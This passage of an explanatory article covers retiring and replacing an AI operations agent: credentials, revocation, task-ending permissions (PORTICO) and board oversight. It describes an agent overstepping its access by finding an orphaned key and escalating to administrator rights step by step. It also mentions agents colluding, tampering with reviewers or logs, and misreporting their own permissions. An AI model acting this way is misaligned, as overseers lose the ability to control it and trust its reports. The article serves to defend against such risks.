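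4. Create a new account. Cleaning up the old one is less work and may be enough for a routine upgrade. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that an agent keep one identity throughout its life, with the model version recorded alongside it. The advantage of a new account is that anything the company forgot to move stops working, whereas on the old account it would continue unnoticed. The usual symptom is a scheduled job that fails because it still refers to the old name. The company also has to copy any restrictions on the old account, such as the rule against deleting tables.

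5. Issue new credentials. A static key is easier to set up than a short-lived token, but NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that it doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has the key can use it. Short-lived tokens raise the problem of how the agent gets its first one. Surapani and colleagues suggest that the first credential should prove only which program is running, and that the system should grant authority to act separately, after checking what the agent wants to do. If an old key's "last used" date keeps changing once the successor has its own keys, something still depends on the old key.

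6. Compare past changes with approved policy. At the invented company, this means going through the 30 merged edits and any changes the agent made in the console. For each change that affects access, the person responsible for the resource decides whether to keep it or reverse it. If the company leaves this until after the changeover, the successor may build on a rule that is about to disappear. Terraform won't reveal a bad edit that somebody merged, so the company has to test the result, for example by trying to reach the billing database from outside its network.

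### Switching over and closing the old access

7. Switch over. If the old agent runs alongside the new one for a week, work continues even when the successor lacks a permission. But both agents can then act on the same fault, and one might restart a server while the other is repairing it. An immediate cutover avoids these collisions, though a missing permission can become an outage. It is the better choice when the company has dismissed the old agent for misconduct. For a routine replacement, the successor could spend a week proposing actions without the authority to carry them out, and then take over all the duties at once, ideally in a single indivisible step like the one in Zhu and Wang's ledger.

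8. Disable the old access in a way that someone can undo. This covers the old account, the two helper accounts and the old keys. If a service can only cancel a key, the company should first confirm that the replacement works. Thirty days is long enough to catch daily, weekly and most monthly jobs. Disabling a few items at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find, because an "access denied" error on Tuesday probably comes from something an engineer disabled on Monday.

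9. Revoke it. A longer trial would catch rarer jobs, but an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can switch a disabled account back on. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent's identity as registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired identity can't do anything, but its records remain available to investigators, which would not be true if the company deleted everything. If the next inventory shows the old account as active, someone has restored it.

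10. Test that the old keys fail. A ticket marked "revoked" shows only that somebody meant to do it. Someone should try each of the six old credentials with a harmless request and save the refusal. Keeping copies of the keys for this test carries some risk, so the company may prefer to ask the issuing service for a key's status, which is safer but less direct. The test should wait until the agent's short-lived token has had time to expire.

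11. Watch for a full business cycle. Suppose the company switches agents on 10 February and revokes the old access on 12 March. On 1 April the finance team's quarterly report fails, because it had been using one of the helper accounts. Seven weeks have passed, and nobody connects the failure with the change of agent. The quick fix is to restore the helper account with everything it could do. With the list from step 2, an engineer can instead give the report its own narrow key.

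### Four options for the invented company

The company could also take one of several shortcuts. The table shows what each leaves behind, assuming the company closes the old account whenever it opens a new one.

| Option | Surplus permissions | Old credentials that still work | Access-widening settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the model | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| Copy the old role to a new account | 25 | 5 | 4 |
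| Give a new account only the 15 permissions it needs | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Full review | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the role removes almost none of the surplus access, because closing the old account ends only the agent's own token. The fresh grant of 15 permissions is much better, but the five credentials and four settings can undo its benefits, and an administrator who looked only at the new account would find nothing wrong.

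#### How one old key can restore administrator access

Suppose that one of the old agent's three access-widening edits changed a trust rule, which lists the accounts that may take on a role. The company has a deployment role with full administrator rights, and originally only its deployment system could use it. During an outage, the old agent added one of its helper accounts to the list, and a colleague merged the edit. The new agent could then regain administrator access as follows:

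1. The new agent, working with its 15 permissions, investigates a failed nightly job and finds the helper account's key in the job's settings file.
2. It logs in with the key. The helper account's own permissions allow it only to read logs and write reports.
3. As the helper, it asks to take on the deployment role. The cloud platform checks the trust rule, finds the helper account on the list and issues temporary administrator credentials.
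4. With those credentials, it can add the 25 surplus permissions to its own account or create new keys.

The new agent could do this without being malicious. The agent in the PocketOS case was trying to finish a routine job when it searched for a token. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. An outsider who found the key could use it the same way.

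The company should both cancel the key and correct the trust rule, although either step would block the route. If it only cancels the key, anyone who later issues a new one for the helper account will reopen the route. If it only corrects the rule, the key will still give access to the logs.

A full review takes the most work, but the next one can be smaller. The old agent made 30 merged edits in 14 months. At that rate, if the company reviews everything at this changeover and replaces the model again three months later, it will have six or seven new edits to check. Checking recent changes may be enough for an ordinary upgrade between full reviews, but a full review is worth the effort after an agent is dismissed for misconduct.

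### Permissions that end with the work

Less access would need reviewing if permissions ended automatically. PORTICO, the software Santos-Grueiro built to deal with lingering authority, does this for coding agents. Someone first writes a contract for the task that lists what the agent may use from the start, what else it may request, which event ends each extra permission, and what is always forbidden.

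When the agent requests an extra permission, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for a particular resource and kind of action. When the closing event occurs, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's available tools and blocks any later use of it. The event must come from a source the agent doesn't control, such as a test run by PORTICO or a decision by an authenticated person. The agent can't end or extend a permission by saying it has finished.

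At the invented company, the contract might let the agent read billing records at any time and request write access while a repair ticket is open. On the night of the bad update, the agent would request write access and repair the records. The write access would end when an engineer closed the ticket in the morning. This works only if the agent can't open or close repair tickets itself.

#### What PORTICO prevented and what it cost

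Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never took them back. Besides the reuse test described earlier, the comparison included six scripted cases in which an old permission would have allowed a forbidden write. PORTICO blocked all six writes, and the other system allowed them. The result was the same in six further cases in which a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, used a permission properly and then received a planted instruction to use it again. Those cases covered changes to files, changes to a code repository's records, and network traffic.

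As in the earlier test, the tests themselves prompted each attempt at reuse. PORTICO also prevented some legitimate work:

| Test | Completed with PORTICO | Completed with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 185 runs of coding tasks, compared with a fixed list of allowed tools | 161 (87%) | 180 (97%) |
| 42 combinations of real code projects and models, compared with permissions that never ended | 31 (74%) | 42 (100%) |

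Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back. Ending permissions is still far more practical than giving an agent a short list and refusing everything else. A version of PORTICO that used such a list completed only 21% of the tasks in the first test. Ending permissions may hinder stronger models less. In a trial of three tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three whether or not permissions ended.

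PORTICO has been tried only on coding tasks, and it controls only the tools that pass through it. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write. If a contract allows something it shouldn't, PORTICO will allow it too.

The tests also didn't include a change of agent, but the design suggests what would happen. If the invented company's agent had worked this way for 14 months, its 18 stale permissions would have ended with the tasks that needed them. The 7 permissions it never needed would still be there if someone had written them into the contract's starting list. The stray keys and the edits that widened access would also remain.

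Standard products don't yet offer this. Surapani and colleagues note that tokens usually expire after a set time, whether or not the task has finished, and found no standard way to withdraw authority partway through a task. They also recommend requiring new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or an existing tool changes, which would catch some surplus access as it arises.

### Who should approve the result

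In a firm where AI agents run the daily business, they will probably do much of this review too. They are well suited to gathering lists from many systems and matching old permissions to old tickets. But the successor should not decide which permissions its own account keeps. It has an interest in keeping extra access, which makes its work easier. It may also make honest mistakes, as the models did when Yan and colleagues asked them to list the permissions a task required.

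Another agent could do the review. In comments to NIST, the identity company SpruceID proposed sending an agent's requests for more access to a human approver "or to another authorized agent". This may be good enough for small, easily reversed requests, but having a separate account doesn't make a second agent independent enough to review 40 inherited permissions. If both agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes. If the same manager wrote their instructions, both may put uptime first. The operations agent may also be able to change the reviewer's settings if it maintains the servers the reviewer runs on. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that agents can work together to do something neither could do alone.

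It makes sense for agents to gather the facts and for the people responsible for each resource to make the decisions. Those people should see only the cases that need judgement. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" out of habit, and a list of 40 permissions, most of them obvious, is likely to get the same response. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing an approver exactly what the agent wants to do, what data is involved, and what prompted the request.

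The board has a different job. It doesn't need to approve each permission, but if it has dismissed an agent, it needs to know that the dismissal took effect. A report from the new agent is weak evidence of that. The board should ask for evidence that someone outside the operations team can check:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Evidence the board can check |
|---|---|---|
| The new account has only 15 permissions | The new agent's summary | A list that an outside engineer exports from the cloud platform |
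| The old keys no longer work | A ticket marked "revoked" | Refused attempts in each issuing service's log |
| The access-widening changes are gone | A Terraform plan with no changes | Attempts to connect from outside, compared with approved policy |
| Nobody has restored the old access | No complaints | A log of all grants since the changeover, kept where the agents can't alter it |

Spot checks can help, but they miss some problems. Suppose the reviewer reports that none of the 30 merged edits widened access, when three did. An outside engineer who checks 10 edits at random has about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the three. With only 30 edits, the engineer can check them all.

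The logs need protection too, because an agent that can edit them can remove the evidence of what it did. Surapani and colleagues describe logs in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later alterations detectable. Such logs still can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Similarly, a signed approval proves that someone's key signed the request, but not that the person understood it.

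The outside engineer also needs access to these systems that doesn't depend on the agents under review. If the operations agent manages the engineer's account, it could limit what the engineer sees, and the board would still be relying on the agent.
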